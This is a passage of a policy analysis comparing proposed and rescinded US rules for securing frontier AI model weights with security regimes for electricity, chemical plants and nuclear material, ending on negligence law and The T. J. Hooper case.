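An exception let companies from the listed places store weights abroad without a licence, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The exception applied only if the storage facility complied with three paragraphs of an annex to the rule. Those paragraphs are the closest the federal government has come to prescribing a security standard for weights.

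The rule also covered some foreign developers. If a company outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US export controls, the same licence requirement applied to the weights. A European developer could therefore have had to meet American security conditions before moving its own model to a data centre in another country.

### The three paragraphs

Paragraph 14 of the annex, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, sets a baseline for the whole facility. The facility must meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level at which the US government approves cloud services for unclassified data, and nine further controls from NIST's general catalogue. It must treat advanced weights as information whose theft, corruption or loss would each have the most serious consequences. The paragraph also bans windows in the core server areas and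 requires either a roving guard patrol around the clock or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response.

Paragraph 15 requires the weights to be kept on devices that no other organisation uses. For every interface that gives even indirect access to the weights, the facility must determine the rate of data output the interface needs to function, monitor the output, and make that rate impossible to exceed. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface may offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' requests, and must go through a thorough security review.

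The six-month test sets a specific data rate for each model. A one-terabyte file would take six months to transfer out at about half a megabit per second, so staff could use any faster interface only for those narrow functions. For a five-terabyte model, the threshold would be about 2.5 megabits per second. The annex doesn't cap the rate, because it allows an interface to carry more data when there is a legitimate need. But an inspector could calculate whether a particular connection needed the stricter design, which isn't possible under the EU Code because it advises limiting output without giving a number.

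Paragraph 18, on staff, requires the facility to vet everyone with access to the building or its systems. The facility should not consider anyone who has worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or an embargoed country for unescorted access, and it must look more closely at people who have worked for companies based there. It also needs a programme for detecting insider threats that follows a guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

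| | EU Code of Practice | Supplement No. 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Ten professionals with up to €1 million, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | The facility analyses its own adversaries |
| Storage of weights | A registry of every device that holds a copy | Devices that no other organisation uses |
| Data leaving through interfaces | Limits, with no figure | Limits based on need, and a stricter design if the weights could leave within six months |
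| Staff | Background checks | Vetting, and exclusion of people with certain past employers |
| Outside review | "As appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate | Yearly, by an accredited assessor |
| Status in December 2026 | In use, voluntary | Never enforced |

The annex required an outside assessor to attest each year that the facility met the baseline, whereas the EU Code leaves outside review largely to the developer. The assessor had to be accredited by the office that runs FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The attestation covered only the controls drawn from NIST's catalogue, so nobody outside the facility had to attest to the dedicated devices or the output limits, the measures written specifically for weights.

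Under the rest of the annex, data centres that wanted standing approval to receive large numbers of chips had to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years, cooperate with the Bureau's audits and show that no owner from an embargoed country could influence them. The annex gave them 30 days to report chips stolen in transit. It set no deadline for reporting stolen weights, although an approved data centre had to tell the Bureau if it failed to meet any requirement.

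### What the rule left open

In its security plan, each facility had to assess "the capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary". The rules on staff and ownership show that the Bureau was worried about China, but the Diffusion Rule does not specify how skilled or well funded an operation the facility should withstand. It prescribed controls and much of the assurance but let the firm choose the security target. The third draft of the EU Code, which appeared two months later, set the target and left the controls and much of the assurance to the firm.

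The rule had a larger gap because the Bureau was using export control law. Export controls apply when something crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States had no duty under the rule to protect them. If a firm held one copy of a model in Virginia and another in Singapore, the three paragraphs would have applied only to the copy in Singapore. A thief could have targeted the Virginia copy instead, and most of the people with access to the model would probably have worked in Virginia too.

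The rule was also lenient about foreign staff. US export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens in an office in California. The Bureau waived this for regular employees of companies based in the listed places, so an American developer could give a foreign engineer on its staff access to the weights without a licence and without following the annex's vetting rules.

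Like the EU Code, the rule exempted models weaker than the best one with published weights, but only the rule specified how to make the comparison. A model was exempt if it took less computation to train than a developer would need to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. A developer could apply this test itself, drawing on opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the Bureau for a ruling. The test would have settled most arguments between a firm and its regulator, though an average over many benchmarks can fail to reveal a single dangerous skill.

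The rule did not restrict publication. A developer that stored its weights abroad had to guard them behind windowless walls but could lawfully post them online. The Bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

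### Withdrawal without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for its three security paragraphs. On 13 May the new administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified this by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

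The announcement did not mention weight security. The complaint about second-tier countries concerned who could buy chips, and the complaint about burdens could apply to any part of the rule. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the security measures were unworkable. It is also hard to show that they would have worked, because no facility ever had to meet them.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for the next 18 months. The Commerce Department told GAO, the congressional watchdog, that it had only begun the process of rescission and that the rule would stay in the Code until that process was complete. In August 2026 the annex was still there, seven months after its compliance date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the rule in November and noted that the government had never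 enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the export category for model weights ended with it on 19 November.

The November rule requires diligence about customers rather than model security. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must find out whether their customers have owners in China or another embargoed country. A data centre abroad that knew exactly who its customers were could comply fully even if it guarded the models on its servers badly.

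A court or a foreign government could still cite the annex after a theft. It shows that in 2025 the US government considered certain measures feasible for data centres holding frontier weights, and it is precise enough to compare with what a developer did. The developer would have a strong reply, because the same government abandoned the list before it took effect and never applied it to weights stored in the United States.

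### Security terms for defence suppliers

Congress has since tried a narrower approach through military procurement. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then write the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing programme for checking contractors' security. The requirements would cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Storing or hosting a model requires holding its weights, so the framework could easily cover them.

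This is a prescribed standard in the sense that a government department writes it. Unlike the state laws, it also has an existing certification programme through which compliance could be checked. The department had learned from its 2019 audit that a contractor's own assurances may be unreliable.

Several features make the framework less useful as a general measure of care, though:

- **It protects the customer.** The statutory wording quoted by the law firm Freshfields describes the aim as reducing "risks to the Department of Defense" from using AI. Theft of a model that the military doesn't use could be just as harmful to everyone else, but falls outside that aim.
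- **It binds by contract.** A developer that finds the terms too demanding can decline to sell to the military. It might also build a separate, well-protected system for the military and leave its commercial copies as they were.
- **Cost may lower it.** AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) summarises the section as requiring the department to tailor security requirements by weighing their costs against their benefits. A developer could argue that the most expensive defences, which are those against foreign states, are not worth the price.

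According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), this section of the same act gives the department 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for AI in its own systems, and requires a report on threats and defences by 31 August. The policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, and should build on existing cybersecurity frameworks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Of these risks, unauthorised access is the closest to weight theft, but the policy covers only military systems and so does not apply to a developer's research servers.

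### The published standards a law could use

A legislature can prescribe some controls by requiring firms to follow existing documents. Supplement No. 10, for example, took its baseline from NIST's catalogue, its system for rating sensitive information from another NIST standard, its advice on running AI systems from a National Security Agency (NSA) paper, its insider programme from CISA, and some of its building requirements from a Defense Department construction manual.

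The Bureau had no such source for the measures specific to weights. It wrote the requirements on dedicated devices, output rates and narrow interfaces itself, in three short clauses. Someone drafting a federal law today would face a similar problem, since NIST's analysis of AI data centre security is still a draft and RAND's scale is not a compliance standard. The most likely shortcut is to build on NIST's strictest general controls, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposes.

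Borrowing also has drawbacks. The annex required firms to follow version 1.0 of CISA's cybersecurity goals, and a regulation that cites a numbered version keeps requiring that version until the regulation is amended. If a rule instead cites the current version, the agency that publishes the document can change firms' legal duties without going through the legislature. Other countries would also come to depend on American agencies. Under the Diffusion Rule, for instance, a data centre in Ireland would have needed an assessor accredited by a US government office.

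NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, had no role under the Diffusion Rule in deciding how firms should protect model weights. Its only role was in judging which published model was the most capable.

### Three bills without a weight standard

Congress has not passed a general law prescribing security controls for model weights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The proposals differ in how much they would still let developers decide.

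Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer's own framework would remain the main document against which to judge that developer's security.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could perhaps refuse a model whose weights were poorly guarded, which would let it enforce its own view of good security. But the approval would come late, because a firm may use a model internally for months before asking to release it.

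The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see much of how a firm handles its weights. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. If a criminal used a stolen model to attack a hospital, this liability might not apply, because the criminal intended the attack.

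### Executive Order 14409 and the classified threshold

The White House chose a voluntary approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and for setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same deadline to design a framework through which developers may give the government early access to such models for up to 30 days.

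Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and that the threshold is secret, while the EU AI Act's criteria are public. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, NIST is only consulted, through the Secretary of Commerce. An intelligence agency therefore leads work that might go to a standards body in other industries. Developers can decline to share their models, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

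The order has little to do with how developers protect weights. Its threshold is based on what a model can do, so even if published, it would only help to identify the models that most need protection. The order does address security in its terms for early access, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, quotes as making access "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity" and other conditions. These conditions apply while the government or its partners are examining a model. They may matter a great deal, since every additional organisation with access to a model is another place it could be stolen from, but they don't specify how a developer should guard its own servers.

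The framework could still affect what people expect of a careful developer. Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order disclaims any power to license models, yet creates processes that "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". If a developer refused early access and its weights were later stolen, a court or an insurer might ask why it had refused. However, hardly anyone can check the framework's terms. In August, The Next Web reported that the expected details had not appeared, and argued that companies faced a barrier they could not publicly evaluate or challenge. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished.

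### Whether a secret standard can be a benchmark abroad

The government has sensible reasons to keep parts of such a system secret. The problems in a test of hacking ability could reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it. Similar reasons would apply to keeping a standard for weight security secret. A thief who knew how much data could leave in a day without setting off an alarm could stay under that limit and steal the weights over several days.

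These reasons are much stronger for some details than for others. Security engineers generally assume that attackers will learn how a system is designed, so they rely on secrets that are easy to change, such as encryption keys. The Diffusion Rule applied a version of this idea. Anyone could read that an interface needed an output limit and that a six-month extraction time triggered stricter treatment, but the actual rates would have stayed in each facility's private records. RAND likewise published its five levels and their typical controls without revealing how any particular company defends itself.

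A US security standard can serve as an international benchmark only if part of it is published. Suppose criminals steal a model from an American company and use it to shut down hospitals in Brazil. Brazil complains, and the US government replies that the company met a classified standard. Brazil can't tell whether that standard was meant to stop amateur hackers or foreign intelligence services, whether the company's duty changed the week before the theft, or whether other American firms have to meet it too. The assurance might be honest, but Brazil would have to trust a government with an interest in the answer.

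A secret standard could work between governments that share it. Close allies already exchange classified information, and their officials could judge a company's conduct against the same document. Even this is uncertain under the 2026 order, because Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Countries without access to the standard may also be the least protected against a stolen model.

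The government could meet most of the objections on both sides by publishing the security target and the required proof while classifying the details of the controls. A rule could state publicly that developers of certain models must withstand attacks by leading state-backed groups, and that an accredited outsider must try to extract the weights every year. The alarm settings and test results could remain secret. A foreign government would then know what the company was required to do, but would still depend on the assessor to learn whether the company had done it.

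## Electricity, chemicals and nuclear security: how older regimes divided the task

The US government has never enforced a security standard for model weights, but it has long regulated security at power companies, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Mitch and colleagues compared these regimes with several others and found that overseers created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. On the electric grid, one careless utility can endanger all the others. An attack on a chemical or nuclear plant may harm the public far more than it harms the owner. Frontier AI has both problems. The three industries divided the work of security between firms and government in quite different ways.

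### Electricity: from voluntary to compulsory rules

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the utilities formed an association, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write them. Members agreed to follow common procedures to stop a local failure from spreading. NERC had no legal power to compel them, and some never fully complied.

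In August 2003 the north-eastern United States suffered the worst blackout in the country's history. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong, according to ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*. Either was possible because the system had been voluntary for 37 years, with no requirement to prove compliance or to have anyone outside the industry approve the rules.

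Draft bills had proposed compulsory standards as early as 1998, before the blackout (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). NERC wanted legal powers, and Congress provided them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Under that act, NERC still writes the standards, but they take effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC cannot rewrite a standard, but it can order NERC to change one. Either body can enforce an approved standard.

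Utilities collectively do much of the drafting, but no single utility can set its own standard, which avoids the main weakness of the state AI laws.

### What utilities did with their discretion

NERC's first eight cybersecurity standards still left utilities a lot of freedom. Utilities had to apply each standard using "reasonable business judgment". NERC's guidance based the meaning of this phrase on company law, where courts rarely overrule directors unless the directors acted fraudulently, in bad faith or with gross negligence. Some requirements also let a utility skip a measure if it documented an "acceptance of risk".

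FERC (2008) approved the standards but ordered NERC to remove both phrases. It reasoned that an attack on one utility could affect the entire grid, so a utility should not judge its own compliance by its business interests. Company law protects directors who make honest decisions on behalf of shareholders, whereas these standards were meant to protect everyone connected to the grid. The same objection applies to an AI developer that accepts a risk of theft when most of the harm would fall on other people.

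Many utilities resisted. Some said they needed room to weigh cost, and one group warned that without the phrase a utility could be liable even if it had acted in good faith. FERC replied that utilities could still consider cost, but that the real issue was whether they took "reasonable and prudent actions" based on an informed understanding of current cybersecurity practice. That is close to a duty of due diligence, but the benchmark is current practice in the field rather than the utility's own plans.

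FERC kept one exception, for measures that were not technically feasible, and interpreted it to include measures that would be unsafe or operationally unreasonable. A utility that relied on the exception had to document it and submit it for approval. The EU Code's phrase "as appropriate" serves a similar purpose, but a developer can rely on it without prior approval.

NERC also argued against prescribing exact techniques. If every utility installed nearly the same defence, one flaw might expose them all, and hackers would know where to focus their attacks. This argument may be even stronger for frontier AI, where a flaw in one widely used security product could expose most of the leading models at once.

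The most serious gap concerned which equipment the standards covered. A utility had to protect only the computer systems connected with its "critical assets", which it identified using its own method of risk assessment. In the second half of 2008, only 31% of the utilities that answered a NERC survey reported having any critical assets (Assante, 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). The figure was 29% among companies that own or operate power stations and under 63% among owners of transmission lines.

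Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, expected utilities to list fairly few critical items because most small utilities own nothing of the highest priority. But he suspected that some had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He asked utilities to treat everything as critical until they could show otherwise. A utility with an empty list could comply with most of the standards without protecting anything. AI developers could do something similar when they set their own capability thresholds.

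NERC eventually drew up 17 uniform criteria, based on features such as voltage and generating capacity, to replace the utilities' own methods. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) approved the change because the utilities' methods generally failed to identify critical assets adequately. The number of control centres classed as critical would rise from 425 to 553, or 74% of all control centres. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, objected that voltage and megawatts do not show how much a facility matters. Critics could say the same of laws that identify dangerous AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. FERC accepted the criteria as an interim step, and a fifth version of the standards replaced them before they took effect.

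### What reviewers found missing

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) compared the compulsory standards with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to good practice. The standards fully covered access control, only partly covered data security and staff training, and did not address risk management strategy. Mitch and colleagues cite this review as a sign that standards written by an industry may be less strict than the government's.

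GAO also found that the analysis used to set the threshold for facilities that had to meet the full set of standards had not considered a coordinated attack on many small sites in different places. Each site might fall below the threshold, yet losing them together could be harder to deal with than losing one large plant.

FERC agreed with GAO, but the fixes took years. In June 2024, NERC submitted a standard on monitoring activity inside utilities' networks. In March 2026, more than six years after GAO's report, FERC approved new protections against coordinated attacks.

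GAO's review found gaps in the rules, but utilities may still have been secure, since a utility can do more than the rules require. GAO could find the gaps because the standards were public and applied to the whole industry. A reviewer of AI developers' frameworks would have to compare a dozen different documents, some with redacted security sections.

### Chemicals: firms write the plans and government approves them

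More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) regulated these sites under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems, but did not prescribe how a facility should achieve them. A warehouse might deter theft with locked cages and guards, while a plant that keeps its chemicals in large fixed tanks might concentrate on its valves and loading bays.

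DHS first decided which facilities were high-risk and placed them in tiers, as GAO described in an earlier review. Each facility assessed its own vulnerabilities and wrote a security plan explaining how it would meet the objectives. DHS inspectors helped facilities develop these plans and allowed alternatives where a measure did not suit the site. After DHS approved a plan, inspectors checked whether the facility had carried out the agreed measures.

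California's SB 53 also requires a firm to follow a security document that it wrote itself. But under the chemical rules, an official first had to judge the document against the government's objectives. Firm B, the hypothetical developer that made two short promises, probably complied with SB 53, but a chemical company with an equally thin plan would likely have had to rewrite it before approval.

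That safeguard depended on officials knowing what good security looked like, but their written guidance on cybersecurity went out of date. The guidance filled seven pages of a May 2009 document, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that DHS had not updated it in more than ten years, although about 3,300 facilities were supposed to use it. The department had no process for routinely reviewing the guidance, and some facilities told reviewers that it was no longer relevant to them.

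Outcome-based standards can adapt to new technology without amendment, as their supporters often argue, in the sense that an objective such as "secure computer systems" can remain valid for decades. But the chemical rules suggest that a firm and its inspector still need current guidance on what satisfies the objective. For model weights, that guidance could become obsolete much faster because the available defences change from year to year.

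The regime also depended on Congress renewing its authority, which expired in 2023. CISA, which ran the programme for DHS, could then no longer enforce it. A facility that now departs from its approved plan does not violate the lapsed rules, but a court could still treat the 18 objectives as evidence of what the government once thought reasonable, much as it could cite the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

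### Nuclear plants: the regulator defines the attacker

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power plant in the United States, and the NRC can suspend or revoke that licence. The NRC sets a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that each plant's defences must be able to defeat, and the operator designs those defences.

The version the NRC adopted in 2007 describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may enter at several points at once, have help from an insider, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. The description also includes vehicle bombs, bombs delivered by boat, and cyberattacks. The NRC publishes this general description but keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

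The NRC prescribes some of the operators' defences. A 2009 rule, for example, required at least ten armed responders at each site. But the main requirement is an outcome. The defences must prevent attackers of the specified kind from causing serious damage to the reactor core. The 2005 energy act, which also made electricity standards compulsory, requires the NRC to test this with mock attacks at least once every three years.

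The EU Code of Practice does roughly the reverse. It lists the measures and requires each developer to define the attacker in its Security Goal, subject to a set minimum.

| | Who defines the attacker | Who chooses the controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No common definition | NERC, with FERC's approval | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC |
| Chemicals | The facility, when it assesses its vulnerabilities | The facility, with government approval | Government inspectors |
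| Nuclear plants | The regulator | Mostly the operator | The regulator, partly through mock attacks |
| EU Code | The developer, above a minimum | The Code, with substitutes allowed | The developer first, then the AI Office |

The order matters most after a successful attack. When saboteurs damage a reactor, investigators can first ask whether the attackers were stronger than the design basis threat. If they were not, the defences should have stopped them, and the operator has to explain the failure. But if a foreign intelligence service stole model weights, the EU's AI Office might first have to argue about whether the developer should have expected such a thief.

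Commercial pressure can also influence a regulator's definition of the threat. In 2006 GAO reported that NRC staff had changed some of their proposals for the design basis threat after the nuclear industry objected. GAO thought this created the appearance that the changes were based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself. When a regulator prescribes the attacker, the argument about cost moves from each company to the regulator, but it at least produces one definition for the whole industry.

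The nuclear rules also leave out some attackers. An older NRC regulation relieves operators of any duty to build special protection against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including foreign governments. Defending against those attacks is the job of the armed forces. Because responsibility is divided between the company and the state, an operator knows where its own duty ends.

For model weights, that boundary would exclude some of the most worrying thieves. RAND's two highest security levels both concern state-backed attackers, and the armed forces can't intercept a hacker at a data centre's fence. A government that wrote a design basis threat for weights would have to either require developers to withstand foreign states or take on part of the defence itself. Putting that decision in writing would be useful, because under present laws a developer and its government could each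 assume that the other is responsible.

### Nuclear material across borders

International law contains both a vague duty to protect dangerous material and a precise one. The vague duty comes from United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It requires every member state to maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures" for materials related to such weapons.

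The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", and it does not specify which attackers to guard against, which measures to take or how to test them. States report to a Security Council committee on what they have done. The committee keeps a record of their laws and helps arrange assistance, but it does not inspect facilities. A state can therefore point to a law on physical protection without showing that its guards could stop an attacker.

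The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which dates from 1980, is more exact. It sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity, and attaches a level of protection to each. Its row for plutonium that has not been irradiated in a reactor sets these limits, shown here with the protection required when the material is in storage during an international shipment:

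| Category | Amount of plutonium | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | Everything in Category II, plus access only for people whose trustworthiness has been checked, and guards in close contact with response forces |
| II | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and a limited number of controlled entrances |
| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | An area with controlled access |

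Even governments that distrust each other can agree that 3 kg of plutonium belongs in the convention's Category I. If thieves took it from an unfenced store during an international shipment, the responsible state could hardly defend itself by saying that its own standard did not require a fence. The convention thus sets a benchmark that does not depend on the state's own judgment. Like the EU Code, though, it defines the required security measures more firmly than the attackers they must stop, and it does not specify how many thieves the guards must be able to defeat.

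These levels originally applied only to international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended the duty of protection to material in domestic use, storage and transport. It requires each state to maintain an "appropriate" regime and to follow twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One principle bases protection on the state's own current evaluation of the threat. Governments accepted exact categories for shipments that crossed borders, but kept much more discretion over facilities at home. Model weights usually sit in domestic data centres, so governments would be just as reluctant to give up that discretion in a treaty on protecting weights.

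Several people and organisations have tried to clarify the wording of Resolution 1540. In 2008 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, argued that if "appropriate effective" meant anything, it should mean that security systems could defeat the threats terrorists and thieves had shown they could pose. This would have set a security target based on evidence of past attacks. The Security Council has not adopted this or any other definition. In 2022 it extended its committee's mandate to 2032 and left the phrase unchanged.

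The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, came closer to a common standard in 2011. Its revised recommendations apply the convention's three categories to material in use and storage, and advise states to define a design basis threat for the most dangerous material. They are not binding in themselves. At a summit on nuclear security in 2014, 35 of the 53 participating countries promised to meet the intent of the recommendations. Russia, which has one of the world's largest stocks of nuclear material, was not among them.

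States have thus accepted a more precise meaning mainly as advice or as a political promise. The 2014 statement came ten years after the resolution, even though nearly every government agreed that terrorists should not obtain plutonium. Agreement on model weights could be harder, because some governments may want to steal them.

### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used the older regimes to design four approaches for AI, and rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely firms would be to comply, and how little it would burden the industry.

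| Option | Security | Compliance | Sparing the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for developers that supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

**Government standards** would combine features of the chemical and nuclear regimes. Congress would empower an agency in the Commerce Department to regulate developers in tiers, based on the computation used to train their models. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to write a security plan that met both compulsory controls and broader objectives, including protection against foreign states. Government hackers would test the developer's defences. The developer would have to report serious breaches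 within 72 hours, and fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. This option would prescribe much of the target, many of the controls and most of the assurance.

**Federal authorisation** would extend FedRAMP, the existing programme for approving cloud services, to AI developers. The required security would depend on how sensitive the government's data was. Models that handled secret intelligence would need the equivalent of RAND's SL5, which is higher than the SL3 and SL4 that the government standards in the first option would generally aim for. Mitch and colleagues still give federal authorisation the lower security rating because it would cover only developers that chose to sell to the government.

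**Industry certification** would resemble the power industry's arrangements before 2005. A consortium of developers would write common standards, hire outside auditors and publish the names of certified firms. Joining would be voluntary, but participants would have to follow the consortium's rules. Mitch and colleagues note that NERC eventually needed legal powers to enforce its standards, and that a consortium of AI firms would have none.

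**Self-regulation** would let each developer choose its own security, while the government offered threat intelligence, help with testing and staff vetting. This is the closest of the four to current US practice.

The ratings are forecasts, because Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to show which older regime gives the best security. Their "High" for government standards reflects broad coverage and strong legal powers, but no one has shown that such standards would prevent more thefts. Some of the ratings are also debatable. For example, the consortium gets a "High" for limiting the burden on industry, but a more detailed comparison in the same study lists that burden as "moderate".

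Their evidence for outside checks is better, and it goes beyond the Defense Department's 2019 audit. For years the US health department relied mainly on health care providers' own assessments of how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Checking would be easier in AI because there are few frontier developers. The health department had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, whereas an AI regulator might have to approve only a dozen security plans.

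### Where the analogy with weights fails

Comparisons between AI and nuclear energy usually concern the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the comparison is attractive because training a frontier model takes scarce, expensive and highly visible equipment. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This may justify regulating chips and data centres on the nuclear model, but the trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy for almost nothing.

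The convention's method of sorting material by mass works poorly for model weights because they can be copied. A thief who steals 1 kg of plutonium cannot copy it to get 2 kg, but a thief with one complete copy of a model has as much as the developer. Destroying nine of ten copies would leave fewer places to guard, but it would not make the remaining copy any less dangerous.

Training computation could replace kilograms as the measure, as it does in RAND's tiers. But 2 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1980, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. In a few years, a model trained with less computation than today's threshold may be able to do what only the largest models can do now. A table of protection levels for weights would therefore need either regular revision or categories based on tested abilities, which are much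 harder for two rival governments to verify than the mass of plutonium.

Theft of model weights is also harder to notice. An inventory should show when plutonium has been removed from a store, but copying a model leaves the original in place and the developer's registry looking complete. The electricity industry learned from blackouts visible to millions of people. A regulator of AI security might go years without learning that its standard had failed, particularly if the thief was an intelligence service that kept the model to itself.

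The harm also falls in different places. Many of the people at risk from a badly guarded chemical plant live nearby and can press their own government for stricter rules. A stolen model can be used against people in any country, including those with no say over the developer's security. These people need an international benchmark more than the plant's neighbours do, but are less able to obtain one.

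The design basis threat would transfer most easily from the older regimes, because a regulator can describe an attacker without weighing or counting what the attacker wants to steal. The regulator would need to revise the description often, as AI models make weaker groups more capable. It would also need a way to test defences against slow, hidden theft, since a one-night mock attack would not reveal whether an intruder could copy the weights over six months.

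## Courts: when a firm's promises or its industry's habits count as reasonable care

If thieves steal a model's weights before any regulator has specified which attackers the developer must guard against or which controls it must use, a court may have to decide whether the developer was careless. In US law, negligence means failing to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others, and a firm can be negligent without breaking any statute. California's SB 53 leaves this duty in place. No American court appears to have ruled on stolen model weights, but judges have long heard defendants argue that they followed common practice in their trade, or that they broke only their own rules.

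### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, at about midnight on the 8th. By noon the next day they were in a gale, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey with its cargo of coal.

The tug masters had radio sets on board that did not work. Four other tugs in the area heard the storm warnings and anchored safely, according to Petersen's summary for law students, *The T.J. Hooper*. The cargo owners also had evidence that the two masters would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts, according to H2O's *The T.J. Hooper*. Working radios would therefore probably have saved the barges.

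In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner appealed a trial judge's finding that its tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked radio sets. Judge Learned Hand upheld the result for the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The owner's best argument was that the trade had not generally adopted radios. But a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and the court answered, as Casebriefs summarises it, that judges decide what care requires and an industry's custom does not dictate it.

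The ruling was less bold than its reputation suggests. Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so the court found no settled custom. It could side with the operators who thought radios necessary, and did not have to require a precaution that every operator had rejected. This makes the case more useful for AI, where developers also differ in the controls they use.

Hand's treatment of the barges is less famous but closer to the problem of weight security. He decided that barges must be ready to meet a March gale, because such gales are not unusual on that coast. That requirement is the maritime equivalent of a security target, and the barge owner did not choose it. Hand accepted that heavy seas can open weak spots in a hull that no diligence would have found, but said this was why a barge needs working pumps. On one barge, the tubes of the steam pump had burst. On the other, a temporary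 partition gave way and coal blocked the pump's suction.

The barge owners' contracts excused them if they had used reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy, so they pleaded due diligence. Hand rejected the defence because he found their inspections of the pumps "perfunctory" and thought proper ones would have prevented the loss. A developer whose intrusion alarms failed during a theft could face similar questions about when it last tested them.

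### Weighing the cost of a control against the risk

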